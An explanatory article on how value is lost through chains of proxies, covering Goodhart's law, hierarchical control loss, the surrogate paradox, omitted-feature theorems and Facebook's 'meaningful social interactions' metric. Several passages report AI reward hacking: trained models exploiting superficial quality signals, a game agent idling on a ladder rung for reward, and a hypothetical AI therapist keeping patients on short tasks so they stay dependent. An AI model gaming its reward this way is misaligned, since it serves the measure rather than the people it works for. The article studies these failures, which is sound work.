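# How a value is lost as it passes through layers of proxies

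## What a chain of proxies is

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of something harder to measure. For example, schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and hospitals use waiting times as a proxy for good care. A chain of proxies forms when several organisations, teams or machines stand between the people who want something and the work meant to provide it. Each one receives a goal, turns it into a number that suits its own position, and passes that number to the next as a goal. Anything left out of the first number is missing from everything that follows, unless somebody puts it back.

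### One chain and the words for its parts

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a chain with social media. Users want meaningful connection with other people. The recommender system, the software that picks the posts each person sees, measures that desire only through engagement metrics, such as clicks or time on the platform. The company tracks daily active users, the number of people who use the product on a given day. Investors in financial markets judge the company by its quarterly revenue.

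A value is what the people served care about, which in this chain is connection. Everything after it is a proxy. A layer is a person, team, firm, regulator or trained model that receives a goal, re-encodes it and passes it on. A link is the step from one layer's goal to the proxy it hands to the next layer. Upstream means nearer to the original value and downstream means further from it, so engagement is upstream of revenue. Daily active users is also a key performance indicator (KPI), a number a firm uses to judge its teams or itself. If engineers train the recommender to raise engagement, the engagement metric supplies its training reward, which is the score they adjust a learning system to increase.

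Investors see the last two numbers in the chain, daily users and revenue, every three months. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September 2026, up 26% from a year earlier. Daily active users across its apps averaged 3.64 billion, up only 3%, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Neighbouring proxies can therefore grow at very different rates, and neither figure measures whether anyone who opened an app got in touch with a friend.

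### Goodhart's law and the four roles

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement about proxies, is usually given as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The law itself goes back to a paper on British monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists it as the first reference to the law. Goodhart's own version was narrower. It said that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018).

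Both versions concern a single measure. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) defines four terms that are more useful for chains. A regulator is any entity with an apparent goal, and the goal is the state it seeks to establish. Agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects to reach that goal. The proxy is the output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate the goal.

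John and colleagues open with Hanoi in 1902. The French colonial government (the regulator) wanted fewer rats (the goal) and paid residents (the agents) one cent for every rat tail (the proxy). Residents delivered thousands of tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because people had left them alive to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the government ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats. John and colleagues call this proxy failure, meaning that the proxy diverges from the goal, though it does not necessarily become useless. It can happen without anyone cheating. The same four terms fit peahens choosing among peacocks, where selection rather than greed causes the divergence.

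A regulator can seldom avoid proxies entirely. The colonial government could not continuously count the rats, no regulator can foresee every consequence of an action, and anyone who has to choose consistently between options needs a single scale to rank them on.

A chain of proxies forms when a party in a hierarchy is both agent and regulator, because the proxy of a higher level typically becomes the goal of the level below. John and colleagues give the example of a company whose management wants profit and sets the sales department a proxy for it, sales revenue. The department adopts revenue as its goal and judges its salespeople by the number of telephone calls they make, so calls become the salespeople's goal. They may keep each call short to fit in more, even when a longer conversation would be more likely to end in a sale. They are then doing well by their own goal and failing only relative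 to revenue or profit, so a claim that a proxy has failed needs to specify whose goal it failed to serve. John and colleagues expect pressure from higher levels to limit this kind of failure.

### Planning alone and planning through an organisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, described the many-link version in his 2007 essay *Lost Purposes*. In its central example, a person who wants chocolate must drive to the supermarket, which requires sitting in the car, which requires opening the car door. Opening the door is valuable only as a step toward the chocolate, so its value is roughly the probability that it leads to chocolate multiplied by how much the person wants chocolate. If the shop turns out to have none, that probability falls to zero, opening the door loses its value, and nobody keeps doing it just because it was part of the plan.

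If several people share the trip, one of them might be paid each time a car door opens, because door openings are easy to count. That person earns the same whether or not the driver gets paid for arriving, the buyer finds chocolate or the eater goes hungry. The contract still pays for door openings when the shelf is empty. A single planner can carry the whole calculation from one step to the next, but an organisation can reward today only what it can measure today and write into a contract, so it pays for intermediate events. According to *Lost Purposes*, each added link loses some information about what the step was for and some of the incentive to care.

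The essay's longer example is American schooling under the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that mandated testing. Politicians have to look active to voters this year, so officials want progress that shows this year. Committees compare textbooks by how many subjects they cover, so publishers include more than a teacher can get through, though they don't want to produce a bad book. The children cannot vote, pay or sit on the committee. The example is an illustration and doesn't measure how much learning was lost along the chain.

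In the comments on *Lost Purposes*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that an organisation may have a different purpose from the one an observer assumes. Schools, for example, may serve to sort students by ability rather than to teach them. His objection matters because any claim that value has been lost depends on which purpose one starts from. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues that one cannot formulate Goodhart's law without first positing a goal. For tracing a chain of proxies, it is enough to define value by what the people served care about. If pupils came to learn, a school that sorts them well but teaches them little has lost the value, whatever social function it performs.

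A single machine can also end up in the door-opener's position if its training rewards the means as well as the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person who picks vegetables over ice cream. This person may like vegetables, or may hate them but want to be healthy. Common methods of learning a reward from people's choices do not distinguish between these motives, and tend to assign to the vegetables themselves the value of the health that the person expects from them.

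Their model shows how much damage a little of this can do. An agent spends long stretches in a common state with no reward. From there it can move to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step, and then to a terminal state, which gives a large reward M before returning the agent to the long wait. The best policy repeats this cycle. But suppose the training reward gives M/20 for each step in the instrumental state. Moving on still gives M, but only once before another long wait with no reward. If the wait is long enough and M large enough, the agent that maximises the training reward stays in the instrumental state permanently. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst average the model allows. The theorem covers only this small environment, where the agent cannot revisit the terminal state often but can stay in the instrumental state indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues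 expect the problem in more complex settings with the same two features but have not proved it there.

### Four ways a link can lose value

The simplest loss is omission, which happens because people who build proxies have limited time and money and leave things out. Before accepting a study, journal editors would like to know whether other researchers will be able to replicate the result. Braganza points out that this information does not exist yet, so it cannot enter the publication records that universities use to make decisions about faculty. Replicability is an omitted feature in this case, a part of the value that the proxy does not measure.

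Aggregation loses a value by combining people into a total. Suppose that a redesign brings two million new people to an app each day and drives away one million who used it to keep up with distant relatives. Daily active users rise by a million. The count is accurate, but it doesn't show what the people who left have lost. In *Full-Stack Alignment*'s chain, this kind of loss can occur at the step to daily active users, which counts each person as one unit.

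Substituting a correlate means replacing the value with something that usually accompanies it. After an omission, the proxy still measures part of the value, but a correlate may measure none of it. For example, the body uses sweetness as a proxy for nutritional value. Aspartame, an artificial sweetener, binds to the same taste receptor as sugar and has an effect about 200 times as strong, without the calories. The broken correlation suits dieters, who, as John and colleagues note, choose aspartame because it lacks the calories, but it would not suit someone who relied on sweetness to find food. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between measure and target in one body of data does not establish that the policy which maximises the measure also maximises the target.

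Omission, aggregation and substitution can all happen when a layer first writes its proxy down, before anyone tries to raise the number. More accurate measurement does not fix them. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), on tuning image-generating models to people's wishes, makes this point about reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict what people prefer. A reward model can predict its target accurately and still lead to results that users dislike, because the target left out context, individual differences or later changes of mind.

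Optimisation pressure is how hard a layer drives a proxy up by search, selection, incentives or training, and it can make the proxy diverge from the goal. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. Counting keystrokes is a reasonable way to measure typing until people are paid for them. For this pressure to push towards failure, according to John and colleagues, the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be ways to produce the proxy without also producing the goal. Training a model can meet both conditions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how high reward goes with real quality early in training, but the model later reaches unfamiliar kinds of output where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

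Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways a proxy can diverge from what it is meant to track. Selecting the highest scores also selects cases that the proxy happens to overrate. Pushing the proxy far enough can lead to conditions where its old relationship to the target no longer holds. An intervention may itself change that relationship, as when someone raises the proxy directly. Other people may also adapt their behavior to the proxy to serve their own goals.

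Pressure on an imperfect proxy does not always harm the goal, though. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), choosing the highest scorers continues to find good ones if very large differences in the goal itself are more common than very large errors in the proxy. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection first stops helping and can then make matters worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a compatible result. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently limited agent can use an imperfect proxy to improve on the present state, but a sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same proxy causes catastrophe. How much value is lost at a link therefore depends on both the proxy and the strength of whatever comes after the link.

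### Branches, loops and targets that travel down

Real chains are messier than a single sequence of proxies. Edelman and colleagues give two versions of theirs. In one, connection passes through engagement metrics and daily active users to revenue; in the other, it passes through daily active users and then "ad impressions", the number of times people see an advertisement. Advertisers form a branch with their own goal, which is unrelated to friendship. Edelman and colleagues also caution that institutions do not form strict hierarchies, and that information about the value need not shrink steadily from one level to the next. Delegation among AI systems adds further links. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes requests that pass from a user to an orchestrating agent, then to a specialist agent, and then to a tool.

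A layer's rank in the organisation is a poor guide to its distance from the original value, because measurements of users move up through a firm and targets move down. The sales chain began with profit at the top and ended with telephone calls. Similarly, a social media firm could set a revenue goal, derive from it a target for daily active users, give a product team an engagement metric and have engineers turn that metric into a training reward. These are the proxies of the opening example in reverse order. The training reward would then be separated from the original value by the layers up to the boardroom and back down, even though the system it trains deals with users directly.

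The British government set hospitals a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* describes research by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who found that managers brought in extra staff and cancelled operations elsewhere while performance was being measured. Managers also kept patients waiting in ambulance queues until they were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission. Ministers saw better figures, but these left out the time patients spent waiting in ambulances, even though the target was meant to shorten their wait.

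A chain can also loop back and change what the people at its start ask for. Edelman and colleagues describe how, in education, political pressure focuses attention on standardised test scores, which then narrow the options that parents and voters consider. Policy debate turns to how to raise the scores, and a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens may never enter it.

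## How loss builds up from link to link

Small losses along a chain can multiply or cancel out, and a chain can end in harm even when every link looks sound. The outcome depends on what kind of loss each link causes and whether the losses at different links are related.

### Williamson's control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson gave the simplest rule in *Hierarchical control and optimum firm size* (1967). He defined control as the fraction a of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. A firm with n levels has n − 1 links between the top manager and the workers, so if a is the same at every link, the workers fulfil a^(n−1) of what the top manager intended. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example with unequal links. If 90% of the top manager's instructions reach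 the middle manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker intact, the worker receives 85.5% of the original instructions intact (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855), a loss of 14.5%. If there are four links and the person at each one carries out 90% of what they were asked to do, about 66% of the original intention is fulfilled.

The multiplication assumes that no later link restores what an earlier one lost. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which each person reproduced a passage or drawing from the previous person's version. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl in turn, it had become a recognisable cat. Bartlett's subjects often believed they had passed on everything important. People in such a chain can distort the message without any motive to do so, and Williamson expected some control loss even among subordinates who fully share their superiors' aims,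 and more among those who don't.

Firms add levels anyway, because they gain from size. In the version of the model presented in Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009), output is (as)^(n−1), where s is the number of subordinates each manager oversees. If s is 5 and a is 0.9, a firm with four levels has 125 production workers and the output of 91 perfectly directed ones. With five levels, it has 625 production workers and the output of 410. The top manager achieves far more in total, but a smaller share of each worker's effort serves the original purpose.

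Removing levels can also increase the loss. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn compare managers who have ten subordinates with those who have five. For a hundred workers, the wider span requires three levels and the narrower one four. If a were 0.9 throughout, the shorter hierarchy would keep 0.81 of the original intention and the taller one 0.73. But a manager with five subordinates has more time for each of them, and if that raises a to 0.94, the taller hierarchy keeps 0.83.

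Mookherjee points out that Williamson assumed the control loss without explaining its source. Later economists looked for that source in incentives. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) models a firm whose managers know more than the owner about what the firm can do, and profit from that knowledge. The owner can recover some of this profit by paying managers less than the full value of what they add, but the firm then runs less efficiently. The loss of efficiency varies with the length of the hierarchy.

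### When losses do not simply multiply

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that the effect of extra levels depends on how supervision works. Loss of control can limit the size of a firm if employees know when they are being monitored, but if they cannot tell, the firm can keep growing however many levels it has. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, employees caught shirking lose pay for the time they did not work, and those who weren't checked get full pay. An employee who might be watched at any moment has a reason to keep working, and so does the supervisor, who is monitored in the same way.

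Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that the result depends on bold extra assumptions, and cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. Even if the result holds, unannounced checks protect only what the supervisor checks for. In the sales department that counts telephone calls, the checks would ensure that the staff made the calls, but the calls could still be short.

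Multiplication can also understate the loss. Mookherjee credits Jean Tirole's 1986 work with turning attention to collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise. An owner who hires a supervisor to report on a worker faces a danger that neither relationship has on its own, because the worker can reward the supervisor for keeping quiet. Someone who measured the loss at each link separately and multiplied the results would miss this collusion.

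Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller took the opposite view in 1980. In their model, each level passes on the message it received multiplied by a factor b, plus a fresh error. They wrote that effective monitoring could bring b below one, and concluded that organisations could grow without limit and lose no efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that a copy would then have to be more faithful than its original. Another problem is that a b below one shrinks the original message by the same factor as the old errors. At b = 0.9, four links leave the message with a weight of 0.66, the same figure as in Williamson's model.

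Errors can offset one another when the message is a quantity, such as a sales forecast. If each level adds an independent error that is as likely to be too high as too low, the typical total error grows only with the square root of the number of links. Four links with a typical error of 1 unit each give a typical total error of 2 units rather than 4. But later errors will not restore an instruction that has dropped out, except by luck, and the same is true of a feature that a proxy omits.

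Loss also depends on how people are arranged. According to *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), enough decision-makers, suitably arranged, can reach perfect decisions however fallible each of them is, if their decisions are better than random. Only the cost prevents this. Suppose three people each transmit a yes-or-no instruction correctly nine times out of ten. If they pass it from one to the next, all three get it right only 73% of the time. If all three hear the original, err independently and report to a fourth person who follows the majority, that person gets it right 97% of the time. But this works only for people who have access to the original, and most layers in a chain of proxies see only the proxy handed to them.

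### Correlations along a chain

People often defend a proxy by citing its correlation with the thing it stands for. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in proportion as the other rises. Suppose that users' sense of connection correlates at 0.6 with time on an app, and time on the app correlates at 0.6 with revenue. The correlation between connection and revenue is the product of the two, 0.36, only if the part of connection that time on the app does not explain is uncorrelated with the part of revenue that time on the app does not explain.

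To see why, put all three quantities on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Connection then equals 0.6 times time on the app plus 0.8 times a remainder. Revenue likewise equals 0.6 times time on the app plus 0.8 times a remainder of its own. The correlation between connection and revenue works out as

0.36 + 0.64r

where r is the correlation between the two remainders. If they are unrelated, r is 0 and the answer is 0.36. But r can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the end-to-end correlation can lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. It could turn negative if, for example, the app earned extra revenue by showing more advertisements per minute, and these drove away people who came only to send a friend a quick message. That quick message is a part of connection that time on the app hardly registers.

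Longer chains widen the range of possible correlations between the value and the final proxy. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and in the worst case the angles along a chain add up. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 53 degrees, so two such links can add up to 106 degrees, which is a correlation of −0.28. The correlation between the two ends is guaranteed to be positive only if the angles total less than 90 degrees.

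| Links | End-to-end correlation at 0.9 per link, unrelated errors | Lowest possible at 0.9 per link | Correlation each link needs to guarantee a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | above 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | above 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.22 | above 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.23 | above 0.92 |

Four links in a row that each correlate at 0.9 do not guarantee that the last proxy even tends to rise with the value, though most analysts would be pleased with any one of those links. This worst case is only a possibility, and the remainders may well be close to unrelated. Finding out how well the last proxy tracks the value requires measuring both on the same people.

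### The surrogate paradox

Even when a proxy correlates strongly with an outcome, raising the proxy may not improve the outcome. Medical researchers have studied this problem closely because clinical trials often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about and is quicker or cheaper to collect.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. Patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced the arrhythmias, so it won approval. Follow-up trials then found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. In this surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes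 the outcome worse. *Novel criteria to exclude the surrogate paradox and their optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues) notes that the paradox can occur even when improving the surrogate does, on average, cause a better outcome. A treatment can therefore do harm even when each link in the chain passes a causal test.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues draw on work by VanderWeele, who described three conditions under which the paradox can arise. These conditions apply equally well outside medicine, as in this example of a messaging app with invented numbers.

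A treatment may also affect the outcome directly, in the opposite direction to its effect through the surrogate. Suppose a redesign leads people to send two more messages a week, each of which adds 1 point of connection. The redesign also adds alerts that interrupt their time with friends, which reduces connection by 3 points. Connection then falls by 1 point overall, even though people send more messages.

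The correlation between a surrogate and an outcome can be misleading when a common cause drives both, a problem called confounding. For example, sociable people might post often and also have close friends, even though posting takes time away from those friends. A firm that noticed only the correlation might get everyone to post more, and friendships would suffer.

The hardest condition to spot is a mismatch between the people whose surrogate improves and the people whose outcome depends on it. Imagine that the app has two groups of users of equal size. After the redesign, heavy users have three more conversations a week, each worth 0.1 points to them, and isolated users have one fewer, which was worth 2 points to them. The average number of conversations rises by 1, and one more conversation is worth 1.05 points on average. But half the users gain 0.3 points and the other half lose 2, so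 the average user ends up 0.85 points worse off. Neither average shows that the redesign took conversations from the people who needed them most.

Statisticians can estimate the risk of the paradox, meaning the probability that a new trial will find effects on the surrogate and the outcome in opposite directions, when several earlier trials measured both. A strong correlation across the earlier trials does not remove the risk if the treatment's effect on the outcome is small, and a weak correlation may be harmless if the effects on both are large. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on these measures by letting the estimate vary between groups of patients, since a new trial may enrol people at higher risk than those in earlier trials. A firm that has recorded only its proxies cannot use this approach, because it requires past measurements of the outcome itself.

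### What happens to omitted features

Loss can also build up when a proxy measures some parts of a value correctly and leaves out the rest, even without garbled messages or misleading correlations. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, and people want more of each. People's true utility, meaning how good a state is for them, depends on every feature, but they give a robot a proxy utility that depends on only some. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum level.

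Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy does measure. This would raise the proxy, so the optimisation could not have finished. The proof does not assume that the robot is hostile to the omitted feature, and it holds for any optimisation method that reaches a final state.

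Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy because these are easier to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, the true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same eventual loss occurred with every other pair of features the proxy could have included.

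The result depends on competition for resources. If diverse content didn't reduce revenue or engagement, a system would gain nothing by removing it. The theorem covers some cases in which the proxy measures no part of the value. If people care only about x, and the robot maximises y, which correlates with x and uses the same resources, then x is the omitted feature and falls to its minimum, however strongly the two were correlated beforehand.

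Driving an omitted feature to its lowest possible value is only sometimes disastrous, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition that establishes when. For any chosen level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad. They prove that this condition holds exactly when pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that the lowest possible value of an omitted feature is low enough.

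The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the theorem about omitted features but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. One of his examples has two features, x and y, neither of which can fall below 0. True utility is x + y, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising x alone drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25, so true utility ends at about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, a utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a utility of 4, because y could not fall below 0. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak a condition to distinguish the loss from the gain.

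The condition is too strong in another respect, because compactness fails for any utility function with a lower limit. A proxy can still push such a world from a good balance into a corner where one feature has everything. Neth shows this by squeezing the utility in his example into a range between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The proxy leads to the same poor corner, but the condition no longer applies.

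Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that every best achievable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Together with the theorem, it implies that maximising the proxy never reaches a best achievable state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor now, and that every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. Actual Balance holds for the person who started with 3 of each feature but fails for the person who started with 2.

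These conditions are easier to accept than compactness because they require less precise claims about value. Actual Balance only requires that people can say which states are better than the present one, without putting numbers on them. But whether it holds depends on the actual starting point, so a crude target can improve a badly run service and damage a good one. The results also concern only the long run and do not establish how soon the harm begins. Neth leaves uncertainty and strategic behaviour for later work.

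### Three layers that each optimise perfectly

Adding a third feature to Neth's example turns it into a hypothetical chain of proxies. Suppose the people an organisation serves value x + y + z, where none of the three can fall below 0 and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 24. A product team can measure only x and y, so it adopts x + y as its goal. The engineers it asks to build a system can record only x quickly enough to train on, so x becomes the training reward.

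| Goal pursued | x | y | z | Value to the people served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y + z | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| x + y | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0 | 7.05 |
| x | 4.46 | 0 | 0 | 4.46 |

Whoever pursues each goal does so perfectly, without making mistakes, cheating or misunderstanding instructions, and each proxy measures only real parts of the value. Even so, the first link loses 22% of the achievable value and the second loses 37% of what remained, which leaves about half.

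The second link can also turn a gain into a loss. If people start with 2 of each feature, their value is 6. Perfectly pursuing x + y would raise it to 7.05, so the product team's proxy would serve them reasonably well, but perfectly pursuing x would lower it to 4.46. Someone who evaluated only the team's metric would correctly conclude that pursuing it improves on the status quo, but the system people actually use would make them worse off.

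The loss also depends on how hard the last layer optimizes its proxy. The starting point uses only half of the resources, since 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If the system uses the spare resources first, it can raise x from 2 to 4 without changing y and z, and the value rises from 6 to 8. To raise x further, it has to take resources from y and z. Driving both to 0 raises x by another 0.46 and lowers the value from 8 to 4.46, so all of the harm comes with the last small gain in the proxy. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues observed similar curves in experiments with reward models.

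The product team would notice part of this. Its measure, x + y, falls from a possible 7.05 to 4.46, so it has a reason to tell the engineers to restore y. If they succeed, the team's score returns to 7.05, its maximum. The missing z does not affect that score, so the team has no sign that anything is still wrong.

In Williamson's model, each additional link at 0.9 removes another tenth of what remains. Here, an additional layer that passed on x unchanged would cause no further loss, because the final value depends on which features survive into the last proxy and how strongly the last layer optimizes it. A long chain can be harmless if every layer keeps all the features that compete for resources, while a single link that drops two of them causes all the damage.

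### When a step towards the goal becomes the goal

In the constructed chain, x was at least part of what people wanted. A proxy can also reward something that people want only because it leads to something else. In the three-state model of Marklund and colleagues, the instrumental state has a true reward of −1 per step. Under quite specific conditions, a small training reward for that state can keep an agent there permanently, so it never reaches the terminal reward M.

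Let ε be the probability per step that an agent trying to leave the common state succeeds. An agent that always moves on earns a true average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the average wait is 100 steps and the true average is 0.97. If the training reward is M/20 for each step in the instrumental state, an agent that stays there collects 5 per step, while one that keeps moving collects about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average falls to −1.

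If the wait averaged only ten steps, the agent would collect 8.75 per step by moving on and would behave as intended. For a reward of M/20, the behaviour changes when ε falls below 1/19. Whether the same flawed reward is harmless or ruinous can therefore depend only on how long the agent must wait.

The general theorem concerns a training reward that mixes each state's true reward with its value, which here means the further reward someone can expect from that state onwards. Marklund and colleagues call the share of value in this mixture the degree of conflation. They prove that for any fixed minimum degree above zero, the worst outcome follows once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The theorem does not cover rewards that are wrong in other ways, and they expect real learned rewards to fit their definition only loosely.

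Common methods of learning rewards can produce complete conflation of reward and value. If people compare single steps and choose the one that leads to better prospects, but the learning method assumes they are judging only the immediate reward, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state model with ε at 0.01, the agent then gets stuck once M is slightly above 1. Comparisons of longer sequences recover a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues find also leads to severe misalignment.

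In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent showed this behaviour in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and any chance of further reward. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients begin treatment by resisting a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer. A system rewarded for each short success might keep asking for short ones, because a patient who recovers no longer needs the system.

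This mistake can happen at many points in a chain of proxies, since each layer's goal is often a step towards the goal of the layer above. However, rewarding intermediate steps does not always cause it. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work by Ng and colleagues, who found a way to add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that the best policies also stay the same if the reward measures how good each action is compared with the best one available. But their agents performed poorly in a set of test environments when a learned reward only approximated that comparison.

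## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranks posts in News Feed, the personalised stream where users spend most of their time on the site. The stated aim was close to what people want from a social network. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the feed would become "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". The proxies for that aim are unusually well documented because a former employee, Frances Haugen, copied a large set of internal documents that reached the press in 2021.

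*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes how Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave product managers a new goal. They had been trying to show people relevant content, and now they had to get users to spend more of their time in contact with friends and relatives. Zuckerberg cited research that watching media passively, especially video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected time on the site to fall. Facebook also had a less public motive, according to internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

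### Turning contact into points

Facebook built the first version of its new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts their authors would then write. The metric's weights therefore reflected partly what users valued and partly what would get them to post more.

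| Interaction, first half of 2018 | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as love, sad or angry), or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points rather than 15 for event replies, but the two accounts otherwise agree. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. "I was so sorry to hear this" and "People like you ruin this country" would both earn 30 points.

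Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The survey had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. But if friends counted in full, the relationship could change a score by a factor of about three, while the type of interaction could change it by a factor of thirty, so a stranger's significant comment earned nine points compared with one for a close friend's like. Many users had also put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare without added text counted as much as five likes.

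Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the survey looked quite limited, since the document doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. What people said to each other was therefore left out from the start.

Two invented posts illustrate this. One is a photo of a woman coming home from hospital, and only her friends respond. The other blames pensioners for the housing shortage, and only strangers respond.

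| | Homecoming photo | Housing post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 × 1 = 100 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Reactions | 20 love × 5 = 100 | 40 angry × 5 = 200 |
| Significant comments | 6 × 30 = 180 | 60 × 30 = 1,800 |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Total before multiplier | 380 | 2,060 |
| Multiplier | 1 (assumed for friends) | 0.3 |
| Score | 380 | 618 |

The quarrel scores higher even after the 70% reduction for interactions between strangers. In 2020, Facebook set an angry reaction at zero points and a love reaction at two. With those values and the other weights unchanged, the quarrel would still score higher, 558 to 320, because most of its points come from comments.

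### From points to targets and predictions

MSI became the News Feed team's target. Axios (2018) reported that Facebook would measure success by engagement, such as comments, instead of time spent. Haugen told a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that employees' bonuses still depended on the metric, according to Good Morning America.

At first MSI also helped with Facebook's older KPIs. An internal note from November 2019, which Metz describes, credits MSI with raising daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at News Feed during 2018, although tests that August had found a fall in time on the platform as a whole. In April 2018, however, Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily users of its Android app in India. According to the note, the company could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September it was using a mixture of the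 two in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions, and that ranking public content was a better strategy. Facebook had introduced MSI partly to reduce passive video watching, but it recommended more video where it risked losing users.

News Feed has to rank a post before the user responds to it, so the software predicts the response. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that the software can use more than 10,000 signals to estimate how likely a post is to produce each kind of engagement, and that it combines these estimates into a single score for each post in each user's feed. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's photo and a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on it. With the 2018 weights, the photo's expected score is (0.2 × 1) + (0.01 × 30) =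 0.5. Another friend's political complaint, with a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a significant comment arguing with it, scores (0.02 × 1) + (0.05 × 30) = 1.52 and appears higher in the feed.

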